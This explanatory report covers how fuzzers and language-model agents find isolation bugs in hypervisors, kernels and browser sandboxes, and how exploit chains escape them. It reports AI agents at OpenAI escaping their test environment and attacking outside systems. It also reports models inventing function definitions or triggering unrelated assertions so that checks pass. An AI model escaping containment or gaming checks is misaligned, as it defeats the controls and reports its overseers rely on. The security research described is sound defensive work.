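# AI-driven vulnerability discovery in hypervisors, kernels and browser sandboxes

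## What do hypervisors, kernels and browser sandboxes isolate, and how does a bug break them?

Hypervisors, operating-system kernels and browser sandboxes let a computer run unvetted programs without giving them full access to the machine. Each enforces an isolation boundary, a limit on what untrusted code can reach. Cloud companies rely on hypervisors to rent parts of one server to unrelated customers. Anyone who opens a web page relies on a browser sandbox, because the page may run JavaScript from an unfamiliar site. These protections are large codebases, written mostly in C or C++, and some of their bugs let a confined program escape.

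People have long looked for such bugs by reading code and by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for failures. They now use language models too. Chrome's security team began using these models in 2023 to improve its fuzzing, and by early 2026 it had built an agent that looked for vulnerabilities across much of the browser's source code, according to Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026). The bugs that these methods can find depend on which code is at each boundary and what a confined program can send to it.

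### The kernel, and the containers that share it

The kernel is the privileged core of an operating system, and every program on the machine shares it. The processor runs the kernel in a mode that can reach all memory and all devices. It runs everything else in a restricted mode, where a program can access only the memory that the kernel has mapped for it. To open a file or send a packet, a program has to make a system call, which is a numbered request with arguments. The kernel checks the request against the caller's permissions and then carries it out or rejects it. The Linux kernel documentation's *Threat model* lists the protections that the kernel "guarantees" on such hardware, starting with ordinary users being able to keep their data from one another.

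System calls are therefore the kernel's main attack surface, meaning the code that untrusted input can reach, and that surface is wide. In *Firecracker*, their paper on the software that isolates customers in Amazon's Lambda service, Agache, Brooker and colleagues (2020) report that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls. They cite a count of 224 for a typical Ubuntu installation.

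A container is a group of ordinary processes to which the kernel gives a private view of the machine, with its own file tree, process list and network interfaces, and a cap on memory and processor time. The kernel can also filter the system calls that a container makes, and Agache and colleagues regard that filter as the most important part of the barrier. But all containers share the host's kernel, so a kernel bug that one container can reach can compromise the host and every other container. Tightening the filter lowers the risk but breaks any program that needs the blocked calls, which is a problem for a company that promises to run whatever its customers upload. Amazon never separated Lambda customers by containers alone, and even before Firecracker it ran each customer's functions in virtual machines that no other customer used.

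Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* reported that in autumn 2026 the security company Depthfirst declared that containers were no longer a security boundary, citing 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities published since January. That count overstates the danger to any particular machine, because a container can reach only part of the kernel and some of the flaws need privileges that many containers lack. The concern about containers sharing a kernel is valid regardless of the count.

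### Hypervisors

A hypervisor runs several virtual machines on one computer and keeps them apart. Each virtual machine, or guest, boots its own kernel, so a program inside it sends its system calls to the guest kernel, not the kernel of the host, the computer underneath. Vercel's *MicroVM vs container* explains that an attacker who takes over the guest kernel must still cross the boundary to the host. Vercel, a cloud company that sells sandboxes in which AI agents run code, puts a container inside a small virtual machine and counts only the virtual machine as a security boundary. Vercel (2026) offered a pool of up to $1 million to researchers who could break out, but an escape from the container into the guest earned no reward.

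Most of a guest's instructions run directly on the processor. When the guest tries to use its virtual hardware, the processor stops it and hands control to the hypervisor. In KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, code in the host kernel handles the interruption and often passes it on to a virtual machine monitor, a user-space program that emulates the guest's disk or network card. The monitor then has to parse a request in which the guest controls every byte. Synacktiv, a security firm that has exploited one of VMware's emulated devices, describes such devices as a well-known attack surface for escapes. QEMU, a popular monitor, emulates more than 40 of them in over 1.4 million lines of code, and KVM adds another 120,000. Firecracker has only a handful of devices and about 50,000 lines. Its designers gave the guest a plain virtual disk and no shared folders, because those would have exposed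 the host's file-system code.

Networking makes a guest harder to isolate because, in many KVM setups, the host kernel handles the guest's packets. In October 2026 the researcher Paulos Yibelo disclosed PwnEscape, a flaw that let a guest take over its host by sending packets. The bug was in the host kernel's IPv4 code, outside both KVM and Firecracker, according to iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout*. The published demonstration ran Firecracker with full privileges and without the extra confinement that production systems should have. KVM runs inside the Linux kernel, so isolation depends on the whole host kernel being correct, as CNews' *Где остановится атака* points out. Xen, a hypervisor that boots before any operating system, runs much less code at that level of privilege and can move device drivers into separate virtual machines, though its developers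 regularly publish vulnerabilities too.

Virtual machines depend on the host kernel far less than containers do, but they still depend on it. Agache and colleagues cite a finding that only 3% of kernel bugs are in frequently used code, which in their experience is largely the code a virtual machine monitor exercises. Few kernel bugs are therefore useful to a guest. PwnEscape needed one, which shows that a bug in the kernel can break the boundary between guest and host. Januscape, a guest-to-host flaw that came to light in July 2026 after 16 years, was in KVM itself, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs* (2026).

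### The browser sandbox

A browser sandbox confines parts of a single application. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, splits the browser into several processes. Renderers handle web pages and run their JavaScript inside the strictest sandbox. The browser process, which can access the user's files and saved passwords, has no sandbox. The operating system provides most of the confinement. On Windows, according to Chromium's *Sandbox*, a renderer's access token lets it open almost nothing itself, so it has to get nearly every resource it uses from the browser process. On desktop computers, site isolation also restricts each renderer to one website's data.

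Chromium's developers assume that any message a renderer sends to the browser process may be malicious. Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers* considers an attacker who already runs machine code in the renderer and can forge any message. The browser process therefore has to check each request against its own records, so that a renderer locked to one site can't get another site's cookies with a forged message. Chrome for Developers' *The Chromium Chronicle #5* advises programmers, "Assume all other processes are already compromised and out to trick you."

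A renderer can also make system calls, so the sandbox depends on operating system code that the browser's developers didn't write. The sandbox documentation lists possible bugs in the operating system among its caveats. On Windows, the developers have blocked renderers from using the large group of system calls that handle windows and graphics, but they know of no practical way to stop sandboxed code from making any system calls at all.

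### Kinds of bug

A vulnerability is a bug that lets someone do what the security rules forbid. Most bugs are not vulnerabilities. For example, Chromium's *Security for Agents*, a guide for AI agents that audit the browser, excludes plain crashes and requires every report to name both a harm to the user and the steps that cause it. An exploit is a program or input that uses one or more vulnerabilities to gain forbidden access, and an escape is an exploit that carries code across an isolation boundary. The guide distinguishes exploits from proofs of concept, which are harmless demonstrations that a bug exists and are often written for bugs that never get an exploit.

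A memory-safety bug reads or writes memory that the program should not touch. In C and C++, the programmer must make sure that a write stays inside its buffer and that an object still exists when the code uses it. If the programmer makes a mistake, an attacker may be able to overwrite something important, such as the address of the code that will run next. In April 2026 Amazon's cloud division patched a bug of this type in one of Firecracker's emulated devices. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had reported it. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), someone with full control of a guest could crash the monitor and perhaps, under further conditions, run code on the host. The bug is a little surprising because Firecracker is written in Rust, a language designed largely to prevent such errors.

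In a logic bug, the code runs as written but breaks a security rule, without corrupting memory. Google's Chrome team found what looks like a logic bug that had existed for more than 13 years. It let a renderer under an attacker's control get the browser process to read local files for it. Another logic bug was in Firecracker's jailer, a wrapper that confines the monitor in case a guest breaks into it. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026), a link in the file system could cause the jailer to overwrite files elsewhere on the host.

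It also matters who knows about a bug. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers don't yet know about. An N-day is one that has been disclosed or patched but remains on machines without the fix. PwnEscape went from zero-day to N-day within weeks. Yibelo found it during Vercel's contest, which opened on 18 August 2026. According to Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape*, kernel developers accepted a fix on 8 October and merged it into the main Linux source on 14 October. From then on, anyone could work out the flaw from the fix, but SUSE and Ubuntu were still preparing some of their patched kernels at the end of the month. The time between a fix becoming visible and its reaching the machines at risk is called the patch gap.

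### From a web page to the host

Suppose someone browsing the web inside a virtual machine opens a hostile page. In 2024 the security company Theori described an attack that starts this way, which it had built from six flaws that vendors had already patched, so a real bug can illustrate each step.

To attack from a web page, an attacker first needs a bug in the renderer. Theori used one in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that made the engine mistake one type of object for another. The attacker's machine code can then run in the renderer, where it can read one site's data but cannot open files. To escape the sandbox, the attacker needs another bug, either in a more privileged process that accepts the renderer's messages or in the operating system. Theori used a Windows kernel bug in which the kernel kept using an object after releasing its memory. Outside the sandbox, the attacker has the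 rights of an ordinary user. Theori then used a logic bug in a Windows driver to gain full control of the guest, a step known as local privilege escalation.

An attacker who controls the guest's kernel can then attack the hypervisor by sending any request to the emulated devices. Theori used two flaws in VMware Workstation, one to leak information from the VMware process on the host and one to run code in it. Attackers often need such a leak because operating systems load programs at unpredictable addresses to make exploits harder. Running code in the VMware process gave Theori only that process's rights. The sixth bug, in the same Windows driver as before but this time on the host, gave Theori control of the whole machine.

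Each flaw gave the attacker only one kind of access, which is why an escape usually takes several flaws. But the number of boundaries does not determine how many bugs an attacker needs. GitHub's *One day short of a full chain* describes an attack that used three bugs to get from a malicious website into the Android kernel. Google Project Zero's *From Chrome renderer code exec to kernel* (2025) describes a single Linux bug that led from code running in Chrome's renderer to control of the kernel. The bug was in an obscure option for passing data between local programs. Chrome never used the option, but its sandbox allowed it until Chrome's developers blocked it after this discovery.

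Projects also differ in how they classify the later bugs in an exploit chain. Linux kernel documentation describes bugs that become usable only after another breach as "only weaknesses". Chromium puts an escape from the renderer in its most severe category, even though the attacker must usually have compromised the renderer first. The two projects' vulnerability counts therefore don't measure quite the same thing.

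### The rule and the code that enforces it

Chromium's sandbox is designed to guarantee what a piece of code can do "no matter what its inputs are". If a renderer has no right to open a file, and the kernel and the browser process enforce this correctly, no sequence of requests will open it, whether a person or an AI composes the sequence. The rule can still be too narrow. Vercel points out that an agent doesn't need to escape the virtual machine if the designers overlooked a single network path. An implementation bug means that some sequence of requests does open the file. That sequence has worked since a programmer committed the code, and the file is safe only as long as nobody finds it.

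How well a real boundary holds depends partly on who is looking for flaws in it. The PwnEscape flaw affected Linux kernels from version 4.4 (2016) to 6.18. Before Vercel's contest, its chief technology officer used an open-weight model without safeguards to try to escape the company's sandbox. The model mapped the guest kernel and wrote a fuzzer but did not escape. Yibelo's team later did, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as its main reasoning engine. iTnews reported that the model usage cost less than $700. The flaw was almost certainly present both times. The comparison is loose because the people, the tools and probably the effort differed, as well as the model.

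When an attack requires a chain of bugs, getting better at finding each one could improve the odds of success much more. If an attack needs three independent bugs and the attacker has a one in ten chance of finding each, it succeeds one time in a thousand. If each chance rises to one in two, it succeeds one time in eight, so a fivefold increase in the chance of finding each bug makes escape 125 times as likely. Real bugs are not independent and nobody knows the real odds, but several imperfect layers together may fail sooner than one would expect from the record of any single layer.

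Isolation might then weaken as models improve, even if its rules stay the same. It might also get stronger, because maintainers can run the same search and fix the bugs they find, which stops both strong and weak attackers from using them. The outcome depends on how many usable bugs remain for better models to find, and on whether fixes reach vulnerable machines before exploits do.

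## How does fuzzing find isolation bugs, and what does it miss?

A fuzzer searches for bugs without any information about the code's purpose. It guides the search by checking whether an input made new code run and whether anything failed. These two signals explain most of what fuzzing finds and misses in isolation boundaries.

### The coverage-guided loop

Coverage-guided fuzzing starts from a few valid inputs, called seeds. The fuzzer picks one, changes it slightly and runs the program on the result. Markers that the compiler added at each branch record which branches ran. The fuzzer keeps any input that reaches a branch no earlier input had reached, so that it can change that input again later, and usually discards the rest. For example, an input that passes a parser's first check becomes a starting point for finding one that passes the second. Over many runs, the kept inputs, called the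 corpus, lead into code that random data would almost never reach.

A program that reads a few bytes past a buffer often keeps running, so a fuzzer that only watched for crashes would miss many memory errors. Fuzzers therefore test a build that includes a sanitizer, which reports a memory error when it happens. The Linux kernel's main sanitizer is KASAN. In its software modes, the compiler inserts a validity check before every memory access, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *The Kernel Address Sanitizer (KASAN)*. These checks catch accesses outside a buffer and uses of memory that the kernel has already released.

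In 2024 Google engineers built a kernel fuzzer for a sample problem from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for automated bug-finding systems. They compiled Linux with coverage markers and KASAN and ran it in a virtual machine. A harness, a small program that passes the fuzzer's input to the code under test, turned each input into system calls. After every run it returned the coverage to AFL, a general-purpose fuzzer, and checked the kernel's log for a KASAN report. The setup worked, but hours of fuzzing did not readily expose the vulnerability unless the engineers supplied seed inputs close to one that would trigger it. The input format was complicated and each run was slow.

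### Fuzzing a kernel

Syzkaller, Google's kernel fuzzer, generates short programs made of system calls. According to its documentation, a manager process on a stable host stores the corpus and the crashes, while the test programs run in virtual machines that the manager can restart. A kernel crash therefore stops one virtual machine without ending the whole search.

Fuzzing system calls with random arguments works poorly because the arguments often depend on each other. Linux's `ioctl` call, for example, takes a command number and a pointer, and the number determines what data the kernel expects at the pointer. A few such calls give access to thousands of driver operations. Syzkaller's developers therefore write descriptions in a language called syzlang, giving the type of each argument, its legal values, and which earlier call produces the file handle that a later call needs. Yang, Zhao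 and Zhang (2024), in *KernelGPT*, consider these descriptions crucial to syzkaller, which had by then found more than 5,000 bugs that kernel developers recognised and fixed. But the descriptions cover only some of the interfaces. Drivers and sockets make up more than two thirds of Linux's code, and many drivers have no descriptions.

Google also runs syzkaller continuously through a service called syzbot, which emails its findings to kernel developers. In *SoK*, Bai, She and colleagues (2026) studied 6,946 syzbot bugs that developers had fixed. With this many bugs, developers have to decide which reports matter, and they often start from the crash description, which can be misleading.

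### An out-of-bounds read that was also a write

In November 2024, syzbot reported a "slab-out-of-bounds Read" in ipset, the part of Linux's firewall code that stores sets of IP addresses (syzbot, *KASAN*, 2024). One type of set covers a continuous range and keeps one bit for each address. The kernel had read eight bytes immediately past the end of an eight-byte buffer. The report didn't mention a write.

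Park (2024), in *netfilter*, traced the bug to a missing range check when submitting a fix. The kernel subtracts the start of the range from an address to find that address's bit. It didn't check whether the address was below the start, so the result could point outside the buffer. When adding an address, the kernel first tests the bit and then sets it. Anthropic later pointed out that KASAN flagged the test because it was the first bad access. The kernel then wrote using the same index, so an attacker could set or clear individual bits of kernel memory within a limited range.

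The report accurately described what KASAN had detected but was a poor guide to severity, since changing kernel memory can give an attacker far more than reading a few stray bytes. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-53141* (2024), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's vulnerability database, rates the flaw as high severity, at 7.8 out of 10. Google marked Park's fix "security-high" when adding it to one of its own kernels.

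Other reports understate the danger too. In Bai and colleagues' data, 26.5% of reports describe something that looks harmless, such as a warning or a hang. For 10.8% of those, or about 200 bugs, the eventual fix changed code relevant to memory safety, though not all were necessarily exploitable. The ipset bug wouldn't be in that count, because its report described a memory error, though the wrong one. Bai and colleagues also cite SyzScope, a tool that explores what the kernel could do after the reported failure. It found that a large fraction of bugs labelled low-risk could have serious consequences, including letting an attacker control which code runs next.

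### Fuzzing a hypervisor

A hypervisor receives input from an entire virtual machine. According to *A Survey of Fuzzing Open-Source Operating Systems* (2025), a guest reaches emulated devices through special port instructions, memory addresses that stand for device registers, and larger data structures that the device fetches from guest memory. The guest kernel can also send the hypervisor direct requests, called hypercalls. Fuzzers can use all of these routes, but the data structures are hard to generate because they often contain pointers to other structures. V-Shuttle, a device fuzzer, automatically breaks these nested structures apart to reach the complex code that processes them. It found 35 previously unknown vulnerabilities in QEMU and VirtualBox, 17 of which received CVE numbers (public vulnerability identifiers), according to *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026).

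Fuzzers built for devices don't test nested virtualization, the feature that lets a cloud customer run a hypervisor inside a virtual machine. The inner hypervisor uses dedicated processor instructions, which the host must emulate in software. The main input to this emulation is a structure of several kilobytes that describes the state of a virtual processor. Intel's rules for which values are valid together fill many pages of its manual, so a host rejects a random structure almost at once.

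*NecoFuzz* (Ishii, Fukai and Shinagawa, 2025) generates a structure, corrects it until it is valid and then breaks selected fields. This keeps the tests near the line between valid and invalid states, where the host's checks are most likely to be wrong. It also tries each state on a real processor, because the manual is incomplete and the fuzzer's model of the rules may contain mistakes.

NecoFuzz covered 84.7% of KVM's nested-virtualization code for Intel processors and 74.2% for AMD. That was 1.4 times syzkaller's coverage on Intel and 11 times on AMD. Syzkaller had therefore reached less than 7% of the AMD code, so years of continuous Linux fuzzing had evidently left part of an important boundary almost untested. NecoFuzz also found six new vulnerabilities across KVM, Xen and VirtualBox, and developers confirmed all six.

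### Fuzzing a browser

Attackers often get into a browser through its JavaScript engine. According to a figure cited in *State-Aware Fuzzing of JavaScript Engines with LLM-Guided Instrumentation* (Wong, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), nearly a third of the exploits used in real attacks in 2024 targeted these engines. Changing random bytes in a script mostly produces syntax errors, so Fuzzilli, a widely used JavaScript engine fuzzer, builds and mutates programs in an intermediate language designed to keep them meaningful, then translates them into JavaScript.

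Chromium's developers also fuzz the messages the renderer sends to more privileged processes, to look for ways out of the renderer. Their tool MojoLPM uses the project's message definitions to generate valid messages and mutate them, much as syzkaller uses its descriptions. A developer still has to write a harness that sets up the objects on the receiving side.

Most of the easy bugs in these engines are gone. *From Coverage to Causes* (2025) reports that several weeks of processor time with standard tools produced no crashes in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Even so, later results suggest that V8 still has more than a few bugs that a fuzzer could find.

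### Missing harnesses and descriptions

A fuzzer cannot test code that its harness never calls in the right way. *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough* (Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in such code in XNU, the kernel of Apple's operating systems. One system call receives several network messages at once and is supposed to reuse a memory structure if it is large enough. The size check was backwards, so the kernel reused structures that were too small and wrote past the end. Any unprivileged program could trigger the error. Apple shipped it in September 2023 and fixed it in March 2026.

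A language model found the mistake by examining the code, where it is easy to see for someone who knows what to look for. A fuzzer would have needed a harness that varied the buffer sizes between calls and controlled the number and size of incoming messages.

Writing such harnesses and descriptions takes expertise, and language models can now do part of the work. KernelGPT gives a model a driver's source code and prompts it to write the syzkaller description. The model can request the code of other functions it needs. A checker then validates the description and returns any errors for the model to repair. For one storage driver, an earlier tool got the device's name wrong because it read the usual field in the source, while this driver sets the name elsewhere. KernelGPT got the name right, and its description led to three new bugs. In total, Yang and colleagues found 24 new Linux bugs with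 KernelGPT, 11 of which received CVE numbers.

Syzkaller's developers asked for some of these descriptions and merged them. But according to syzkaller's December 2025 documentation, all its descriptions are manually written and no fully automatic method is ready. The claim that they are all manually written may be out of date.

Models can also write harnesses that look right but test nothing useful. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) found that models sometimes invented their own definitions of functions, which could get a harness past validation without exercising the real code. The researchers added checks for this, tried their improved method on 243 functions from open-source projects, and found 15 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 11 projects. This is encouraging for fuzzing in general, but a harness for a hypervisor or a browser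 process needs much more setup than one for a single function.

### States that look the same to the fuzzer

A fuzzer can often run the faulty line of code without triggering the bug. In 2022, V8 had a vulnerability in the shortcuts it saves to speed up repeated property lookups. V8 checked the type of one object and then applied the saved shortcut to another, incompatible object. Safe and vulnerable runs could execute exactly the same branches. Once a coverage-guided fuzzer has covered those branches, it does not keep a new input just for coming close to the bad combination of objects.

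Wong and colleagues examined 35 V8 vulnerabilities with working exploits and found that 31 crossed an internal boundary, meaning that one function or phase of the engine established a condition and another relied on it or broke it. Their system, StateLens, uses a language model to choose which internal conditions to watch, based on comments, old bug reports and assertions (checks that record what programmers expect to be true). In V8, for example, one assertion checks that an object still keeps its properties in a compact array after a certain update, but an old bug report shows that the update can switch the object to a hash table, so that switch is worth watching. StateLens adds small probes to the engine, and the fuzzer keeps any input that produces a new combination of values, even if it reaches no new code.

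StateLens is built on Fuzzilli and differs from it only in this feedback, so any difference in their results probably comes from the feedback. Over 72 hours on six engines, StateLens found 39 distinct bugs and Fuzzilli found 23. Their branch coverage was nearly identical, at 15.9% and 15.3% on V8. A longer campaign found 68 new bugs, at least 35 with security implications.

Each 72-hour run used ten processor cores, or about a month of processor time, which is comparable to the several weeks of earlier fuzzing that had produced no crash in V8. The typical StateLens run found 14 bugs in V8. The V8 versions and test conditions may have differed, but the earlier lack of crashes was probably due more to the fuzzers' limitations than to an absence of bugs.

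The results also depended on which events the probes tracked. StateLens found 19 bugs in V8 and QuickJS, a smaller engine, when GPT-5.1 wrote the probes, compared with 16 for GLM 4.7 and 13 for GPT-5 Mini. GLM 4.7 wrote more probes than GPT-5.1, but Wong and colleagues found that the weaker models' probes tended to track coarse events, such as entry into a function, that had little to do with the engine's internal changes.

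Coverage is a weak measure of progress in kernels as well. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) reports that Psyzkaller, a version of syzkaller that learns from past runs how to generate better seeds, raised branch coverage by only 4.6–7.0% but crashes by 110–187%. Psyzkaller found eight previously unknown bugs, so the number of distinct flaws found may not have risen as much as the number of crashes.

### Races

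A race is a bug that appears only when two threads run in a particular order. Bajaj and colleagues found one in the Linux code that combines several network interfaces into one. To broadcast a packet, the kernel copies it for every interface except the last, which gets the original. If another thread added an interface at the wrong moment, the sending thread could treat two interfaces as the last and use the original packet again after releasing it. The bug lasted from January 2022 to March 2026 despite continuous fuzzing and code review, and the fix changed one line.

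A fuzzer could easily cover the sending code and the configuration code separately, but coverage didn't show progress towards the right timing until the race happened. The researchers had a language model identify related functions on both sides and used a syzkaller feature to concentrate testing on them. Their model-assisted work on Linux has produced about 200 distinct crashes, and more than 20 of the bugs have CVE numbers so far. These totals come from a bug hunt, so they don't show how many crashes syzkaller would have found without the model in the same computing time.

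A fuzzer may find a race once without anyone being able to trigger it again. In Bai and colleagues' data, 44.7% of concurrency bugs had no reproducer, a program that repeats the failure, compared with 22.4% of other bugs. Bajaj and colleagues gave an agent the crash report for the networking bug. The agent worked out the likely cause and, after many failed attempts over several hours, wrote a program that confirmed it.

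### Bugs that cause no crash

A sanitizer can't detect a logic bug if every memory access is valid. In Chrome's 13-year-old file-reading flaw, for example, the browser process only opened files, which it is allowed to do. A fuzzer could have triggered the bug without reporting it.

Researchers can give a fuzzer other definitions of failure. Some JavaScript fuzzers run the same program in different ways and report any difference in the results. But someone has to find a comparison or rule that separates correct from incorrect behaviour, and few security rules are available in a form a program can check.

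Many of V8's memory errors also begin as logic bugs. *Agentic Fuzzing* (Park and Yun, 2026) describes one in which a compiler stored a count in 16 bits, so a count above 65,535 wrapped round to a small number and could lead to memory corruption. An assertion guarded against this, but only in debug builds. Triggering the bug took a WebAssembly program with two tables of 33,000 branches, all leading to the same place. Random mutation is very unlikely to produce such a program. Agents found the bug by reasoning from old bugs to similar ones.

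### Where fuzzing still does well

Google's Chrome team wrote in July 2026 that fuzzing was still "especially effective" for bugs caused by interactions between distant parts of the code or by a combination of seemingly unrelated operations. A fuzzer can trigger these combinations by chance, while a person or model reading the code needs some reason to consider the distant parts together.

This seems to conflict with the V8 study, in which fuzzers missed bugs that crossed internal boundaries. The results may differ because some bugs require a more precise combination than others. Random search works well when many different inputs cause a visible failure, but it needs help of the kind StateLens provides when only one exact state triggers the bug and the fuzzer gets no feedback that an input is getting closer.

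Wong and colleagues also asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to search QuickJS directly. It found one real bug, which StateLens had also found, and reported several false positives. A single search of one small engine is weak evidence about agents, but it gives no reason to stop fuzzing.

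## How do language-model agents such as Big Sleep search for bugs?

An agent built on a language model searches more like a human auditor than a fuzzer. It reads the source code, forms a theory about a possible bug and, if its tools allow, runs the program to test the theory. Names, comments and earlier fixes help because they show what the programmer meant the code to do. The scaffold, meaning the tools, prompts and control program around the model, determines where the agent looks and what counts as proof. Much of the thinking behind today's scaffolds was already in an experiment Google began in 2023.

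### Naptime

Naptime was the first agent from Project Zero, Google's team for finding zero-days. Glazunov and Brand (2024) tested it on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark from Meta that includes small generated programs with memory errors. Meta had given each model a program's source file and asked for an input that would break it. The models couldn't write out their reasoning or try the input, and they scored very low. Glazunov and Brand thought the task was unrealistically hard, since people find vulnerabilities by repeatedly guessing and testing.

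Naptime gave the model four tools. A code browser showed the source of any function and the places that used it. A Python interpreter let the model do exact arithmetic and build complicated inputs. A debugger ran the target program, paused it at chosen points and showed the values of its variables. A reporter let the model give up or claim success, and a separate controller checked each claim of success, usually by seeing whether the program crashed. The researchers compiled the target with AddressSanitizer, which detects memory errors in ordinary programs as KASAN does in the Linux kernel.

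On the buffer-overflow tests, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.02 out of 1 with Meta's prompt and a single attempt. Taking the best of 20 attempts raised that only to 0.20. With Naptime it scored 0.71 on one attempt and 1.00 with ten, so the tools helped far more than the retries. On the harder memory-corruption tests, Naptime helped little on a single attempt, scoring 0.36 compared with 0.32 without it, but much more over 20 attempts, scoring 0.76 compared with 0.42. Glazunov and Brand had hoped that a model would weigh several theories within one run, but this was very inefficient, and starting many separate runs worked better. That approach depends on the automatic check, because without it someone would have to read 20 claims to find the right one.

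The check could also count a crash that didn't come from the intended bug. Some of the harder programs contained an assertion that failed on any unexpected character, so models could pass by triggering it. After the researchers removed the assertion, GPT-4 Turbo's score over 20 attempts fell from 0.76 to 0.55. They also warned that every test program had a bug the model's input could reach. In real software, much of the work is deciding where to look.

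### Big Sleep and the first SQLite bug

Variant analysis makes that decision easier by starting from a known bug. The programmer may have made the same mistake elsewhere, and the fix may cover only one of several ways to trigger the flaw. Project Zero had noticed that attackers kept using variants of bugs that vendors had already patched.

Naptime grew into Big Sleep, a joint project with Google DeepMind. Google Project Zero (2024) chose SQLite, a database engine that applications include as a library, for the agent's first large test on real software. The researchers collected recent changes to SQLite's code and removed the trivial ones by hand. They then gave the agent the description and text of each change and asked it to look for related problems that might remain.

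One Big Sleep run, using Gemini 1.5 Pro, found a memory-safety bug in SQLite. SQLite uses −1 as a special column number for a row's built-in ID. One function did not handle this value correctly and used it to calculate a position in a small array, so certain queries wrote to memory just below the array. Project Zero considered the bug exploitable and reported it in early October 2024. SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before the bug had reached an official release.

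The agent started from a large change that was only loosely related to the bug and formed a vague hypothesis that SQLite was mishandling the conditions in a query. It tried to run a test that came with the change, but the test needed an extension missing from that build. It searched the source for a suitable built-in feature and wrote a query that used it. The query crashed the program, but through a slightly different bug from the one the agent was looking for. The agent explained the cause accurately only after the crash. If it had been able to read the code but not run it, it would probably have reported the wrong bug or none.

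The crash was a failed assertion in a debug build, which proved that the code had a bug but not that an attacker could exploit it. The researchers had to work out that a release build, which omits the assertion, would corrupt memory.

Fuzzers had missed the bug partly because one harness didn't include the relevant extension and another contained an older copy of the function. The team then ran AFL on a suitable build for 150 hours of processor time, with the relevant keywords in its corpus, and it still didn't find the bug. Coverage was a poor guide here, as it was for V8. Even so, the team thought that a target-specific fuzzer would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep. That was a reasonable view in 2024, when the evidence was one bug found by an experimental system.

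### The second SQLite bug

In 2025 Big Sleep started from a different kind of clue, signs that attackers were preparing to use a zero-day. Google's threat-intelligence group had found the signs but could not tell which vulnerability was involved, according to The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*. The group passed the clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to find a flaw in SQLite, now known as CVE-2025-6965. Walker (2025), in *A summer of security*, said this was probably the first time an AI agent had directly stopped an attempt to exploit a vulnerability in real attacks.

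The bug involved a number too large for its storage, like the count in V8's compiler. According to Google's advisory, forwarded in the security mailing-list post *SQLite* (Coopersmith, 2025), SQLite stored a column's index in 32 bits and then truncated it to 16. In a query with more than 32,767 columns, the index became negative, and the code read and then wrote outside an array. SQLite's developers fixed the bug in late June 2025, within days of the report.

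It is unclear how much the agent contributed to this success. Joyce (2025) wrote in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that without Big Sleep, a person would have had to compare two versions of the source code by hand, which suggests the clues had already narrowed the search a good deal. Google declined to describe the clues or name the attackers, so outsiders can't judge how difficult the remaining search was.

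SQLite stores data for an application and runs inside it with the same rights. It is not designed to confine untrusted programs. SQLite's developers say that every past vulnerability required an attacker who could already run SQL commands or make the application open a malicious database file. Few applications allow either. The main exceptions they name are Chrome and Safari, which let web pages run SQL inside the browser sandbox. An attacker who used a SQLite bug there would still have to escape the sandbox. The two cases are therefore evidence of how agents search, but they provide little evidence of how well hypervisors, kernels or sandboxes contain attackers.

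### A scaffold from 2026, step by step

Big Sleep's researchers had to choose the code changes it started from. *Assessing the Evolution of LLM Capability in Software Vulnerability Research* (Lbath, Suri et al., 2026) rates systems by how much of the work a person still has to do. According to the paper, the agents of 2024 could plan a whole search but still needed someone to prepare each target or help when they got stuck. From mid-2025, some could finish a search on a given target without help.

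Anthropic's scaffold is of this later kind. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes its use with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic at first gave only to selected partners. The scaffold first starts a container, isolated from the internet and other systems, that holds the project's source code and a working copy of the program. This isolation matters because an agent that looks for vulnerabilities may exploit one. Lbath and colleagues report that in July 2026, agents under evaluation at OpenAI escaped their environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and attacked several outside systems.

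The model then ranks every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, while one that parses data from the internet or checks users' passwords might get a 5. The search starts with the highest-ranked files.

Each file gets its own agent, a copy of Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, with a one-paragraph prompt that is essentially a request to find a vulnerability. Naptime had also relied on many independent attempts, but identical agents with the same instructions would tend to find the same easy bug hundreds of times. Giving each agent a different file to focus on makes such duplicates less likely.

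The agent reads the code and forms a hypothesis, for example that a length check misses a certain case. It runs the program to test this, using a debugger or adding debugging code if needed, and repeats these steps as necessary. It finally either concludes that there is no bug or writes a report with a proof of concept and instructions for reproducing the problem.

Finally, a second agent receives the report and decides whether the bug is "real and interesting". It also filters out bugs that are real but trivial, such as those that affect almost nobody. Anthropic sends the most severe of the remaining bugs to human reviewers before reporting them to the software's maintainers.

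Anthropic didn't need to design separate tools, as Project Zero had for Naptime, because a general coding agent can already browse code, run programs and use a debugger. The scaffold mainly adds a way to divide up the code and filter the results. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The run that found the most serious bug cost under $50, but nobody could have predicted which run that would be.

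### How Chrome's scaffold differs

Anthropic's scaffold can start on an unfamiliar project with almost no preparation. The Chrome team searches the same browser repeatedly, so it is worth teaching its agents about that code. Google gave them a knowledge base containing all of Chrome's known CVEs and its entire Git history, the record of every change to the code. The agents can use it to look up facts missing from the model's training data and to do variant analysis across the whole project.

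The team encourages developers to add files named SECURITY.md that describe the trust boundaries in their part of the code. A model can't always infer these boundaries from a function's code. Suppose a function in the browser process opens any file whose name it receives. The same code may be harmless if the name always comes from elsewhere in the browser process, but it may let a web attacker read private files if a renderer can supply the name.

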